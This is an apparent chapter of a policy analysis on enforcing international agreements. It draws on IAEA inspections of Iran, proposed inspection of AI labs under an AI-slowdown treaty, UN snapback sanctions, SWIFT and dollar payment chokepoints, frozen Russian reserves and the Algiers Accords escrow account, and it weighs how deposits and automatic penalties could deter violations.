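A warning also has to come early enough for someone to act on it. The Board took longer to refer Iran than the 12 months Baruch allowed for building a bomb after seizing a plant. A response that needs a Board vote in Vienna and then a Security Council vote in New York is too slow for a violator that fast, although an air force could respond within days.

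North Korea is the best evidence that a state can expel inspectors, leave the treaty and gain more than it loses. It kept its weapons, and because it was already poor and isolated, it had less to lose from the sanctions other states could threaten. Iran has lost far more, but its losses are poor evidence that expulsion brings punishment. Inspectors had been in its plants two days before the bombing began, and Iran had not yet passed the law that suspended cooperation.

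A government comparing North Korea and Iran might decide that partial cooperation is the most dangerous policy, since Iran let inspectors in and had no bomb to deter an attack. It might also worry that declarations help an enemy choose targets. Iran has asked the IAEA to protect its confidential information, citing an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The United States and Israel probably already knew where the main plants were, but this fear makes honest declarations harder to get.

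The coercion came from states with bombers, which did not need the IAEA's permission. The agency itself did not come to dominate anyone. The strikes wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also left the agency unable to account for the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium.

### Inspectors inside AI companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection" for a treaty to slow AI development, in which the United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk through offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of what the chips were doing. They would see about as much as a company's own head of security, but they could not change anything.

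The article argues that this needs no new technology, because AI companies already log their experiments and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. To enforce a ban on AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves, inspectors would pick out the jobs using the most computing power and check what each was for. They could have AI agents search the records first. One objection is that a rival would learn a company's trade secrets. The article replies that governments can already steal these secrets. Even if they can, a government worried about theft would find it hard to hand over the files.

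Two longer studies are more cautious about what inspectors could verify today. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious work would make it possible. They expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) also find that most technical methods need years of research. But they argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

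Much of this disagreement is about how much a government would let foreigners see. Harack and colleagues assume a treaty may have to cover militaries and intelligence agencies, which will not open their files to a rival. They therefore want special hardware that checks compliance without revealing secrets. Proposals for whole-lab inspection assume governments will be frightened enough to open everything. Such inspection could start much sooner but would depend almost entirely on the host's continued permission.

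| Method | What monitors could see | If the host refuses entry |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Experiments, hardware and staff | Stops |
| Read-only access to logs, code and messages | The purpose of each large computing job | Stops when the host closes the accounts |
| Chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they are | Stops, and the last count goes out of date |
| Repeating some declared jobs in a trusted data centre | Whether the host described them truthfully | Stops, because the host must supply code and data |
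| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Stops if the host disconnects them, though silence is a warning |
| Chip makers' sales records | How many chips a country has bought | Continues for chips made abroad |
| Satellite images | Large buildings and power equipment | Continues |
| Whistleblowers | Potentially anything | Continues, at greater risk to them |

The methods that still work after a country refuses to cooperate mostly show how much computing power it has, with little detail about how it uses that power. Harack and colleagues similarly expect methods that need no cooperation to show only the "broad shape" of another state's activities. Even that picture may be incomplete. Scher and Thiergart warn that secret data centres may be hard to find, and that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together.

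A refusal to admit inspectors would also need a faster response at a data centre than at a uranium store. A government with 60% enriched uranium still has to enrich it further and build a weapon, but a company with 100,000 working chips could begin a forbidden training run an hour after the inspectors left. If the run took two months, a body as slow as the IAEA's Board would still be discussing a referral a year after the run ended. The government could copy the finished model to other sites, and returning inspectors could not know how many copies existed, as with Iran's centrifuges.

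### What a smarter analyst could add

An AI system might be a much better inspector than a human team while it has access. It could check every log against the electricity bills and notice false entries that people would miss. Once the host refuses entry, though, the AI has only the information that still comes out.

In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. A better analyst might identify the vehicles and estimate how many trips they made, but could not determine how much uranium was underground, because the images don't show it.

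Data centres pose the same difficulty. Scher and Thiergart doubt that monitors could tell what chips are doing from their power use if a well-resourced state tried to disguise it. They think this might be feasible if monitors could see the code for a while and learn what legitimate jobs look like, but a host that expels inspectors can also change its code. An AI system could still find that a country had bought 100,000 chips and declared only 80,000, but somebody would have to go and find the other 20,000.

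Under the whole-lab proposal, if a government refuses or revokes access, its rival could restrict chip exports, sabotage key suppliers, or use cyberattacks to spoil training runs. States would decide when to use these sanctions and acts of force, and the inspectors would gain no new powers.

The article's main precedent, the inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear forces, also ended in a refusal. The inspections had gone on for more than two decades when both governments paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty that provided for them. The inspectors still knew how to count warheads but no longer had permission to enter the bases. A treaty can discourage such a refusal by fixing a consequence in advance, such as chips that stop working when they lose contact with the monitor,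 but its enforcer then needs more than the power to report.

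## Sanctions that return automatically, and control of payments

The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran knew that a permanent member of the Security Council could easily block new sanctions. They agreed on the sanctions in advance and arranged for the Council to vote on keeping them lifted, so that a veto would restore them. Diplomats call this "snapback". Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, and the UN's sanctions returned on schedule, but Russia and China refuse to recognise them. Stopping a country's payments takes less cooperation. Much of the world's cross-border money passes through a few institutions in Belgium and New York, and the governments with power over them can shut out a foreign bank without its own government's help.

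### A veto in reverse

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which all 15 members supported, ended the sanctions in six earlier resolutions but left a way to restore them:

1. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". It needed neither proof nor a seconder.
2. The notification started a 30-day clock. If no member proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within 10 days, the Council's president had to propose one.
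3. Unless the Council adopted that resolution, the old sanctions applied again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

A Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto, so one permanent member can normally protect an accused state by vetoing any resolution to punish it. Under the snapback, however, the Council had to pass a resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted. If 14 members had voted for that resolution and France alone had voted against, the sanctions would have returned. A Russian veto would have had the same effect, so Russia could not use one to protect Iran.

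Russia and China accepted this procedure only for Iran and only for ten years; it was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Iran had also stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. A government that used the snapback therefore had to expect to lose whatever remained of the deal.

The first attempt to use it failed because of a dispute over who was entitled to start the process. The United States sent a notification in August 2020, although President Trump had left the deal two years earlier. It argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed, and the Council's president took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, but almost no other government acted on the declaration. The Biden administration withdrew it the following February.

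### The clock runs out

Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, sent their notification on 28 August 2025, according to The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025). South Korea, which held the Council's presidency in September, proposed the required resolution, and the Council voted on it on 19 September. Only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in favour, according to Mishra's *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. With only four votes in favour, the resolution would have failed even if no member had held a veto.

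A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months. *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (UN News, 2025) reports that the proposal failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September (midnight GMT).

Russia objected before the first vote that there were no legal, political or procedural reasons to start the process, and called the three European governments "chronic violators" of the deal themselves (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). Iran's ambassador called the result unlawful and told reporters that his country recognised no obligation to implement it (United Nations, *UN / IRAN SNAPBACK*). Russia has since also argued that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and that the Council has finished with the Iranian nuclear question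 (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026), which would mean that the sanctions never returned and no longer can.

### What the Council could not restore

A UN sanction has little effect until governments write it into their own laws and enforce it. The European Union did so within two days of the UN sanctions on Iran returning. It also froze the assets of Iran's central bank and banned imports of Iranian oil, which the UN resolutions had never done. China, which had been buying roughly nine-tenths of Iran's exported oil, kept buying it.

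The UN's own bodies for checking compliance did not resume work. The old resolutions provided for a panel of independent experts to investigate violations, but the Council appoints such experts by consensus. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that a year passed without agreement on who should serve. On 10 September 2026, the day after the IAEA referred Iran to the Council, Russia and China were opposing an effort to revive the committee that oversees the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On 17 September they vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

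The 2015 arrangement reversed the veto for one decision but left it unchanged for the decisions that followed. A treaty with penalties that take effect without a vote would also have to settle in advance who monitors them, who pays the monitors, and what happens when a large member refuses to take part.

The threat of snapback had not deterred Iran from breaking the deal either. When Iran began breaking it in 2019, the United States had already imposed the sanctions that hurt most, so the UN's would have added little. In the earlier formula, *L* has to be a loss that the state can still avoid by complying, and Iran was already suffering most of the loss that sanctions could cause.

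### Where a payment can be stopped

Suppose an Iranian refinery wants to pay a Korean manufacturer $1 million for pumps. The refinery's bank has to tell the Korean bank, securely and in a standard format, who is paying whom. Banks send such instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries messages but holds no money.

The dollars move through accounts in the United States. Most foreign banks can't settle dollar payments directly, so they hold accounts with large "correspondent" banks that can. To make a $1 million payment, one correspondent transfers the money to another, usually through a New York clearing system called CHIPS or through the Federal Reserve. American law applies to those banks even when the buyer, the seller and the pumps are all in Asia.

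When a central bank puts savings into a European government bond, a securities depository such as Euroclear, in Brussels, records who owns the bond, collects the interest, and receives the cash when the bond matures. If the law forbids Euroclear to pay the central bank, the cash stays at Euroclear.

| Chokepoint | Who can order it to refuse a customer | What the customer can still do |
|---|---|---|
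| SWIFT | The EU and Belgium by law, the United States by threatening penalties | Send instructions by slower and less secure routes |
| Dollar clearing through correspondent banks | The United States | Pay in another currency, or barter |
| Euroclear | The EU and Belgium | Go to court, or retaliate against foreign property at home |

Nobody designed these institutions to enforce treaties. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces how banks created SWIFT in 1973, largely because they feared depending on a rival system owned by what is now Citibank. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries sent 6.5 billion messages a year through it. Each new member made SWIFT more useful to the next, and a bank that left would have had to persuade its partners to leave too.

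### Watching a network and cutting access to it

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that globalisation concentrates power because so many networks grow around a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates are always visible. It can also deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect. They call exploiting either effect "weaponized interdependence". *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term by the bargaining advantage that such interdependence gives.

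Governments can start monitoring payments before anyone considers blocking them, as happened with SWIFT. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for access to SWIFT's records, and SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded the data by subpoena. SWIFT kept a complete copy of its records in Virginia, within reach of American courts, so it complied. European politicians objected when the programme became public, but their governments came to accept it because the US shared its findings.

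Reporting and sanctioning, the two lowest levels of enforcement, can therefore run through the same hub. Iran could expel IAEA inspectors from its own territory, but it had no such power over the US Treasury in Virginia.

Farrell and Newman argue that a government with a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States hosted much of the internet and monitored it on a vast scale, but it had few legal means of making internet companies cut off other countries. The EU had legal authority over SWIFT, but its institutions were divided, so it was slow to use that authority without American prodding. Some markets have no hub. The oil market, for example, has so many buyers and sellers that no single company can shut a producer out.

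### Iran's banks, in 2012 and 2018

Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions were using SWIFT in 2010. In early 2012 an American pressure group campaigned to have them removed, and a Senate committee approved language that would have let the US government punish SWIFT for serving them. In March the EU banned services like SWIFT's from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected as many as 30 banks, including the central bank. SWIFT's chief executive called the step extraordinary and unprecedented. The banks returned in 2016, after the nuclear deal took effect.

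In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal against Europe's wishes, and in November it sanctioned 50 Iranian banks and their subsidiaries. The EU had forbidden European companies to comply with the renewed American sanctions. SWIFT, a European company, suspended the main Iranian banks anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman attribute its decision to the threat of American penalties. Bruno Le Maire, then France's finance minister, complained that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

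No treaty had granted the United States this power. Banks had joined SWIFT and opened dollar accounts for convenience, and their governments discovered later that they had given this power away. The 2018 case is good evidence that the power to sanction can produce a dominant actor, because the United States overruled its own allies as well as its adversary.

### Russia's frozen reserves

Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU and the G7 countries froze the Russian central bank's reserves in their jurisdictions. Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026) puts the total at about €260 billion, with about €210 billion of it in the EU, mostly at Euroclear. The headline refers to private Russian investors, who have recovered much of their money. The freeze required no soldiers and covered nearly half of Russia's reserves.

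At the end of September 2026, Euroclear still held €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets on its balance sheet, according to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). Many of the bonds have matured, so most of this is now cash. The EU has sent Ukraine some of the proceeds from investing the cash, but it has not touched the principal.

European governments have found it easier to hold Russian assets than to spend them. In late 2025 they considered using the assets to finance a large loan to Ukraine. Belgium resisted because it would have faced the lawsuits and any Russian retaliation. The EU instead borrowed €90 billion in the ordinary way (The Brussels Times, *EU: No visible appetite to reopen Russian assets issue*, 2026). Four member states tried to revive the idea in August 2026 (Euronews, *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian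 assets to support Ukraine*, 2026). In November, EU leaders failed to agree on a further loan of €45 billion, and *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (Eyal, 2026) describes the use of the Russian assets as still in dispute.

Euroclear fears that it would lose the Russian assets in a confiscation but still owe Russia the money if a court later ruled against it. Its chief executive, Valérie Urbain, said in November that the Russian funds made up more than 80% of its balance sheet and that no amount of capital would let it survive a confiscation or forced transfer (Kommersant, *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы*, 2026). Russia's central bank is already suing, and that month it asked a Belgian court to send a bailiff to seize documents from Euroclear's headquarters (The Brussels Times, *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear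 to court seeking documents*, 2026).

The EU has also made the freeze harder to end. Until December 2025 it lapsed every six months unless all 27 governments renewed it, so Hungary alone could have released the money. The EU then used an emergency clause, which needed only a qualified majority, to keep the assets frozen until it decides otherwise. As with the snapback, a failure to agree now leaves the penalty in place. In December 2026 Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said members had agreed not to release the assets until Russia pays reparations to Ukraine, according to Lenta.ru's *Каллас раскрыла договоренность ЕС по российским активам* (2026).

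### Economic damage

Sanctions make countries poorer, though economists disagree about how much. Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier (2015), in *The Impact of UN and US Economic Sanctions on GDP Growth*, studied 160 countries between 1976 and 2012 and estimated that UN sanctions cut a target's output per person by about a quarter over ten years. In a later study with Jerg Gutmann, they compared each country before and after sanctions began and found a fall of only 2.8% in the first two years. These estimates differ enough that treaty designers should not treat either as settled. Countries under sanctions are often also at war or badly governed, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the sanctions.

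Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, and its economy shrank by about 7% in 2012. After 2018 its oil exports fell from around 2.5 million barrels a day to less than half a million. Iran's removal from SWIFT coincided with oil embargoes and pressure on its customers, so nobody can say how much of the damage the removal did by itself.

Russia has suffered much less than forecasters expected. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund predicted that its economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by less than 2% and grew in each of the next two years, helped by military spending and by sales of energy that Europe was slow to stop buying. The frozen reserves were savings, which Russia could do without as long as it earned enough from exports.

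### Changes of policy

Sanctions can make a government poorer without changing what it does. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues judged about a third of some 200 sanctions episodes at least partly successful. The rate was about half when the sanctioning states wanted a modest change, and about a fifth when they wanted to stop a military adventure. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that in most of the others, the target had given way to force or had never made the concession.

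Sanctions caused Iran severe economic pain after both 2012 and 2018, but it responded differently each time. After 2012 it negotiated, and its foreign minister made the return to SWIFT a priority in the talks. The sanctioning powers were united and offered to lift the sanctions in return for limits on enrichment. After 2018 Iran enriched more uranium. It had already accepted those limits and the United States had imposed the sanctions anyway, so Iranian leaders had little reason to think that another concession would bring relief. Sanctions on Russia have made the war in Ukraine more expensive without ending it.

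These records probably understate what a penalty fixed in advance could do. When a threat works, nobody imposes sanctions, so the records don't include the success. An automatic enforcer would work mainly through such threats, but it would also face the targets that are hardest to coerce. A state that expects to gain a decisive military lead from AI is more like the military adventurers in Hufbauer's data than like a government asked to release a few prisoners.

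Sanctions also work slowly. An enforcer could block payments within minutes, but the damage builds up over months and years, and a forbidden training run might take only two months. Sanctions could deter such a run only if the violator believed that they would last and that the model would not give it a way to escape them.

### What an automatic enforcer would need

Payment controls are already partly automated. The US Treasury publishes its sanctions lists as data files, and banks' software checks every international payment against them. Clerks review the doubtful matches. Officials still decide which names go on the lists, but they don't vote on each transfer.

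To take over that decision, an AI enforcer would first need legal authority over the operators. Neither SWIFT nor a New York bank may cut off a customer on the instructions of a treaty body's software. Belgium, the EU and the United States would have to pass laws making the enforcer's findings binding before anyone knew which state would be penalized. They would also have to decide what powers their courts would have over those findings. In 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the sanctions on Bank Mellat, one of Iran's largest banks, because the EU had not produced enough evidence. An automatic penalty would be little faster than an ordinary one if judges could suspend it on the day it began, but without that power an innocent bank would have no remedy for a software error.

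The enforcer would also need a trigger that a machine can read. Governments can argue for years over what counts as "significant non-performance". Resolution 2231 avoided that argument by making the trigger a participant's notification rather than a finding about Iran's conduct. Software can check a signed message and count 30 days. Software could even have prevented the quarrel of 2020 if the treaty had listed whose signatures counted and cancelled the signature of any state that left.

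A trigger this simple can cause false alarms. Suppose any one of six governments can start the penalty, and each independently has a 5% chance per year of doing so over an unrelated quarrel. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Requiring two signatures would reduce that to about 3%, but a cheat with influence over five of the six governments could then prevent any penalty. A trigger based on measurements, such as a count of missing chips, would avoid this trade-off only if the parties trusted the instruments.

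Finally, the host governments would have to keep consenting. Only a few would need to agree to set up the system, which makes it far easier to create than a UN army, but those same few could also end it. If Congress repealed the law binding the New York banks, the enforcer would lose its control over dollar payments that day, regardless of the treaty's terms or the quality of the enforcer's software.

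### Whether use drives states away

The more a government exploits a hub, the more reason others have to build a way round it. Farrell and Newman expected this, and quote Vladimir Putin's 2014 warning that the Americans were cutting the branch they sat on. They thought American power was in greater danger if allies defected, because European governments have the companies and institutions to create a rival hub.

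In 2019 Britain, France and Germany made Europe's first attempt to let its firms trade with Iran without dollars, by setting up a company called INSTEX. It completed only one transaction, a sale of medical goods, and closed in 2023. Most European firms stood to lose more business in America than they could gain in Iran.

China has got further with its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which opened in 2015 and clears payments in yuan. In 2024 it handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion), 43% more than the year before. That is somewhat under $100 billion per working day, while CHIPS handles about $1.8 trillion. If it kept growing at 43% a year, CIPS would take about eight years to reach CHIPS's volume. Many of its payments also still begin as SWIFT messages. In 2025 the yuan accounted for about 3% of payments sent through SWIFT, and the dollar for nearly half.

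However, a country under sanctions doesn't need a payment system as large as the dollar's. All trade between Russia and China came to about $245 billion in 2024, or $1 billion per working day, which is roughly 1% of what CIPS already carried. The obstacle was that banks feared losing their own dollar accounts. After Washington threatened in December 2023 to punish foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry, many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments, even though those payments were in yuan and broke no Chinese law.

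So American control of payments is weakening, but so far more slowly than the objection implies. It is still strong enough to frighten even banks that have an alternative. It would weaken faster if China's government guaranteed its banks against the loss of dollar business, or used a few small banks with no dollar accounts for sensitive trade, which it has partly begun to do. An enforcer that depended on the dollar would lose its power gradually, over years, starting with its power over China, the state that an AI treaty would most need to bind.

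### Turning a hub against its host

Suppose the United States, the EU and China sign an AI treaty, and the enforcer finds a secret American data centre. It orders the New York banks to stop clearing payments for the US Treasury. The penalty would fail within hours, because the banks' managers are subject to American law, the president can issue an emergency order telling them to ignore the instruction, and the Federal Reserve can settle the payments itself. China's government could likewise block a penalty against China imposed through CIPS, its cross-border payment system.

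A host state has less control over a payments hub when the hub's operators have something to lose in another country. SWIFT defied EU policy in 2018 because its directors and member banks feared American penalties. That case shows only that a stronger state can overrule a weaker host. If the EU ordered SWIFT to cut off American banks, the same fear would push SWIFT to refuse, and complying would badly hurt Europe's own banks, which would lose their American partners.

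The parties could instead use their chokepoints against each other. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets for motors and missiles. When it restricted exports in 2025, American manufacturers quickly ran short. A treaty could direct the enforcer to use dollar clearing against China and rare earths against the United States, so that each party would control the penalty it wanted to apply. Each government would still have to trust the other not to use its chokepoint to press unrelated demands, as states already do with chip exports. Both would also spend the treaty's early years building substitutes.

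Russia tried to prepare in this way. After the sanctions over its 2014 seizure of Crimea, its central bank sold most of its dollars and bought euros, yuan and gold. By early 2022 only about 11% of its reserves were in dollars, but about a third were in euros, apparently because it did not expect Europe to freeze them. The freeze caught so much money because it was a surprise, which is also why it could not have deterred the invasion. If the EU had announced the penalty a year earlier, Russia would have had a reason not to invade, but also a year to move its euros, unless it had already pledged them under rules that prevented withdrawal.

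## Money held by a third party: the Iran–United States Security Account

Iran and the United States set up a pledge of this kind in January 1981, when they had no diplomatic relations. Iranian militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and the United States had frozen Iran's assets ten days later. Iran still held 52 Americans. The settlement, known as the Algiers Accords, placed a billion dollars of Iranian money in a Dutch bank to pay Americans who won claims against Iran. This arrangement is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something of value under fixed rules for its release.

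### Prisoners for gold

Neither government would go first, so Algeria acted as go-between. The two sides signed no joint treaty. Instead, the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) listed what each had promised. The exchange had three steps:

1. The United States moved gold, cash and securities worth $7.955 billion to the Bank of England, into an account in the name of Algeria's central bank.
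2. Algeria's central bank confirmed that the assets had arrived, and Iran then had to let the Americans leave.
3. Algeria certified that all 52 had left safely, and its central bank released the assets. Of the total, $3.667 billion repaid bank loans to Iran, $1.418 billion stayed in escrow to cover other debts to American banks, and Iran received the remaining $2.87 billion.

Until Algeria certified the prisoners' departure, either side could cancel on 72 hours' notice. If Iran cancelled, the assets went back to the United States. If the United States cancelled, Iran could still collect the assets by getting the prisoners out within the 72 hours. Without that rule, the United States could have kept the assets by cancelling while the prisoners' plane was in the air.

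The 52 Americans flew out on 20 January. The exchange was much easier to arrange than the one Baruch proposed in 1946, because the intermediaries, Algeria and the Bank of England, could count the people and gold being exchanged. Both sides could also complete their part within days.

A later exchange shows why the holder's independence matters. In September 2023, Iran freed five Americans, and $6 billion of its oil money moved from South Korea to Qatar for Iran to spend on food and medicine. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, the United States and Qatar agreed to keep Iran from using the money. In 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *US, Qatar work to release billions to Iran for humanitarian goods* described a plan to let Iran start spending $6 billion still in Qatar.

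### A billion dollars for claims

American companies had also sued Iran in American courts over broken contracts and seized property, and judges had frozen Iranian assets there. Under the Accords, the United States ended those lawsuits and the claims went to a new tribunal in The Hague. Each government appoints three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six choose the other three.

In August 1981 the United States transferred another $2.038 billion to the N.V. Settlement Bank of the Netherlands, which the Dutch central bank managed under an agreement with Iran (Government of the Netherlands, 1981). The Settlement Bank put $1 billion into the Security Account and sent Iran the rest. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award.

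The two governments soon quarrelled over the interest earned by the Security Account. The United States wanted it added to the account, and Iran wanted it back. In 1982 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal put it in a separate account, which Iran could use to replenish the Security Account.

Iran still owned the money but could not withdraw it. If the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal awarded an American company $10 million, the company could collect from the account without asking Iran. Lisa Grosh, a State Department lawyer, told Congress that American citizens and companies had received more than $2.5 billion in awards and settlements (Grosh (2016), in *Statement of Lisa Grosh*). That included a single payment of $105 million from the account, which the tribunal recorded in 1990 and which settled many claims of under $250,000 each. John Kerry, then secretary of state, said the process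 had resolved all of the roughly 4,700 private American claims (The Iran Primer, *US-Iran Financial Settlement Controversy*).

Few bodies with so little power have collected so much from a hostile government. Neither Algeria nor the Netherlands gained any hold over Iran beyond the account itself. But the United States had already frozen the money before the talks began, so Iran was agreeing to leave behind part of something it could not use anyway. Persuading a government to hand over money it controls would be harder. (Russia had never pledged the reserves that the EU froze in 2022.)

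### Iran stops refilling the account

Iran topped up the account for years. On 5 November 1992, after several large awards, the balance fell to about $253.6 million, and Iran stopped replenishing it. The United States brought a case in September 1993, and the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal issued *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) more than seven years later.

Iran argued that the account already held enough. By the 1999 hearing, it counted only two pending private claims, worth at most $62 million before interest. It also pointed out that the United States had posted no deposit, and it blamed low oil prices and the war with Iraq for its own shortage of money. The tribunal found that the treaty required $500 million, whatever the remaining claims were worth. Nobody could know what those claims would cost until the judges decided them, and the United States also had a large counterclaim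 pending.

Iran was therefore in breach, but the tribunal did not order it to pay, saying it expected Iran to comply. It also refused to let the United States restore the balance by paying into the account any money it came to owe Iran.

Iran still did not pay. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the tribunal formally requested that Iran refill the account, and acknowledged that it had no power to enforce its own decisions. The United States had asked the tribunal to suspend Iran's remaining claims until Iran complied, but the tribunal refused because its job was to decide claims. By then every American company and citizen with an award had been paid, so Iran's breach had cost them nothing, and Iran had promised to add more money if the account ever ran short.

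Iran could not recover the money already in the Netherlands, but it could break its promise to add more without penalty under the treaty. The treaty could have required American payments to Iran to go into the account whenever the balance was low. In 1996, Iran agreed to let part of one such payment go into the account.

Iran's own large claims, many of them over weapons the Shah had ordered, gave it another reason to keep taking part. They worked somewhat like a second deposit, because Iran would have put them at risk by walking out. In January 2016 the United States settled one of these claims for $1.7 billion, of which about $1.3 billion was interest. Some are still pending, and Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the tribunal heard the largest of them in 2019 and is still deliberating.

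The Security Account covered only debts. The Accords also contain an American pledge not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, politically or militarily, but no money secured it. When Iran brought a case under that clause in 1996, American lawyers argued that it was only a general political commitment. Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34* reports that the case is still undecided, and that Iran has apparently filed another over American military operations since early 2025. By November 2026 Iran was seeking $290 billion in damages from the United States, according to CNA's *Iran seeks US$290 billion in damages against the US* (2026), but there is no escrow account to pay it.

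### What makes good collateral

Rulers used hostages as collateral long before they used bank accounts. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes the nuclear balance of terror as a modern version of the ancient custom of exchanging hostages, in which each side has the other's population at its mercy. A hostage makes a promise believable because the person making the promise has already handed over something they could lose by breaking it.

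In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business. A supplier that builds a machine to make parts for only one customer may ask for a deposit, because the machine is nearly worthless if the customer cancels. The deposit discourages the customer from cancelling, but it also gives the supplier a reason to provoke a cancellation and keep the money. The best collateral is therefore something only the giver values. Williamson wrote that a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the ugly one as a hostage, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

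This protection has two drawbacks. Worthless collateral does not compensate the supplier for the machine, and the holder may have no reason to carry out the threat. In 1526 Francis I of France, a prisoner of the emperor Charles V, promised him Burgundy and sent two young sons to Spain as security. Once home, Francis repudiated the treaty. Charles had nothing to gain by harming the boys, so he kept them for four years and then returned them for a ransom of two million gold crowns, without ever getting Burgundy.

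Money fails Williamson's test because it is worth as much to Washington as to Tehran. If the United States had held the Security Account and also judged the claims, it could have awarded itself the money. The Accords prevented this by having a bank hold the money and separate judges, who could not keep any of it, decide the claims. A treaty could also require the holder to destroy forfeited money. A government would then gain nothing by falsely accusing its rival, but a real victim would receive no compensation.

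### How large a deposit

A deposit supplies in advance the loss *L* in the earlier condition for deterrence, *p* × *L* > *G*. If *D* is the deposit and *r* is the chance that the holder actually takes it after a violation comes to light, the condition becomes:

*p* × *r* × *D* > *G*

A reliable escrow agent brings *r* close to 1, but an honest state can still lose its deposit, *D*, through a mistake. If *f* is the chance of that and *B* is what the treaty is worth to an honest member, the state will join only if *f* × *D* < *B*.

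In the missile example, with an 80% chance of detection, a deposit of 13 is enough to deter cheating if the holder always acts. An honest state, which gains 5 from the treaty, would accept up to a 38% risk of wrongly losing the deposit. If the gain from cheating were 1,000, the deposit would have to exceed 1,250, and an honest state would join only if the risk of wrongly losing it were below 0.4%.

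In another example, one state has a national income of $20 trillion a year and the other has $500 billion. Inspectors again catch 80% of violations, and the holder always acts.

| Violation | Gain to the cheat | Deposit must exceed | Share of the rich state's yearly income | Share of the poor state's yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly selling banned chips | $1 billion | $1.25 billion | 0.006% | 0.25% |
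| Winning a commercial lead with a forbidden AI model | $40 billion | $50 billion | 0.25% | 10% |
| Gaining military dominance | $10 trillion | $12.5 trillion | 62.5% | 2,500% |

The figure for dominance is based on an assumed value of $500 billion a year forever, which at 5% interest equals $10 trillion today. Many governments would value dominance more highly. Even at this valuation, the deposit would be about as large as the foreign currency reserves of all the world's central banks combined, and the poor state could not raise it.

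Equal deposits deter a rich state less than a poor one. A deposit of $5 billion is 1% of the poor state's yearly income but only 0.025% of the rich state's. If each posted 1% of its income, the rich state would deposit $200 billion and the poor one $5 billion. Those sums would deter the rich state from violations worth less than $160 billion, and the poor state from violations worth less than $4 billion. Although this seems fairer, the poor state's deposit would be too small to deter it from seeking power over the rich one, because that power would be worth far more than the poor state's own economy.

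Holding the money in advance only partly solves the problem of late punishment. A violator cannot withhold money that the bank already has, but if it has become dominant, it can threaten the Netherlands until the bank gives the money back. Then *r* falls towards zero, and a larger deposit hardly helps.

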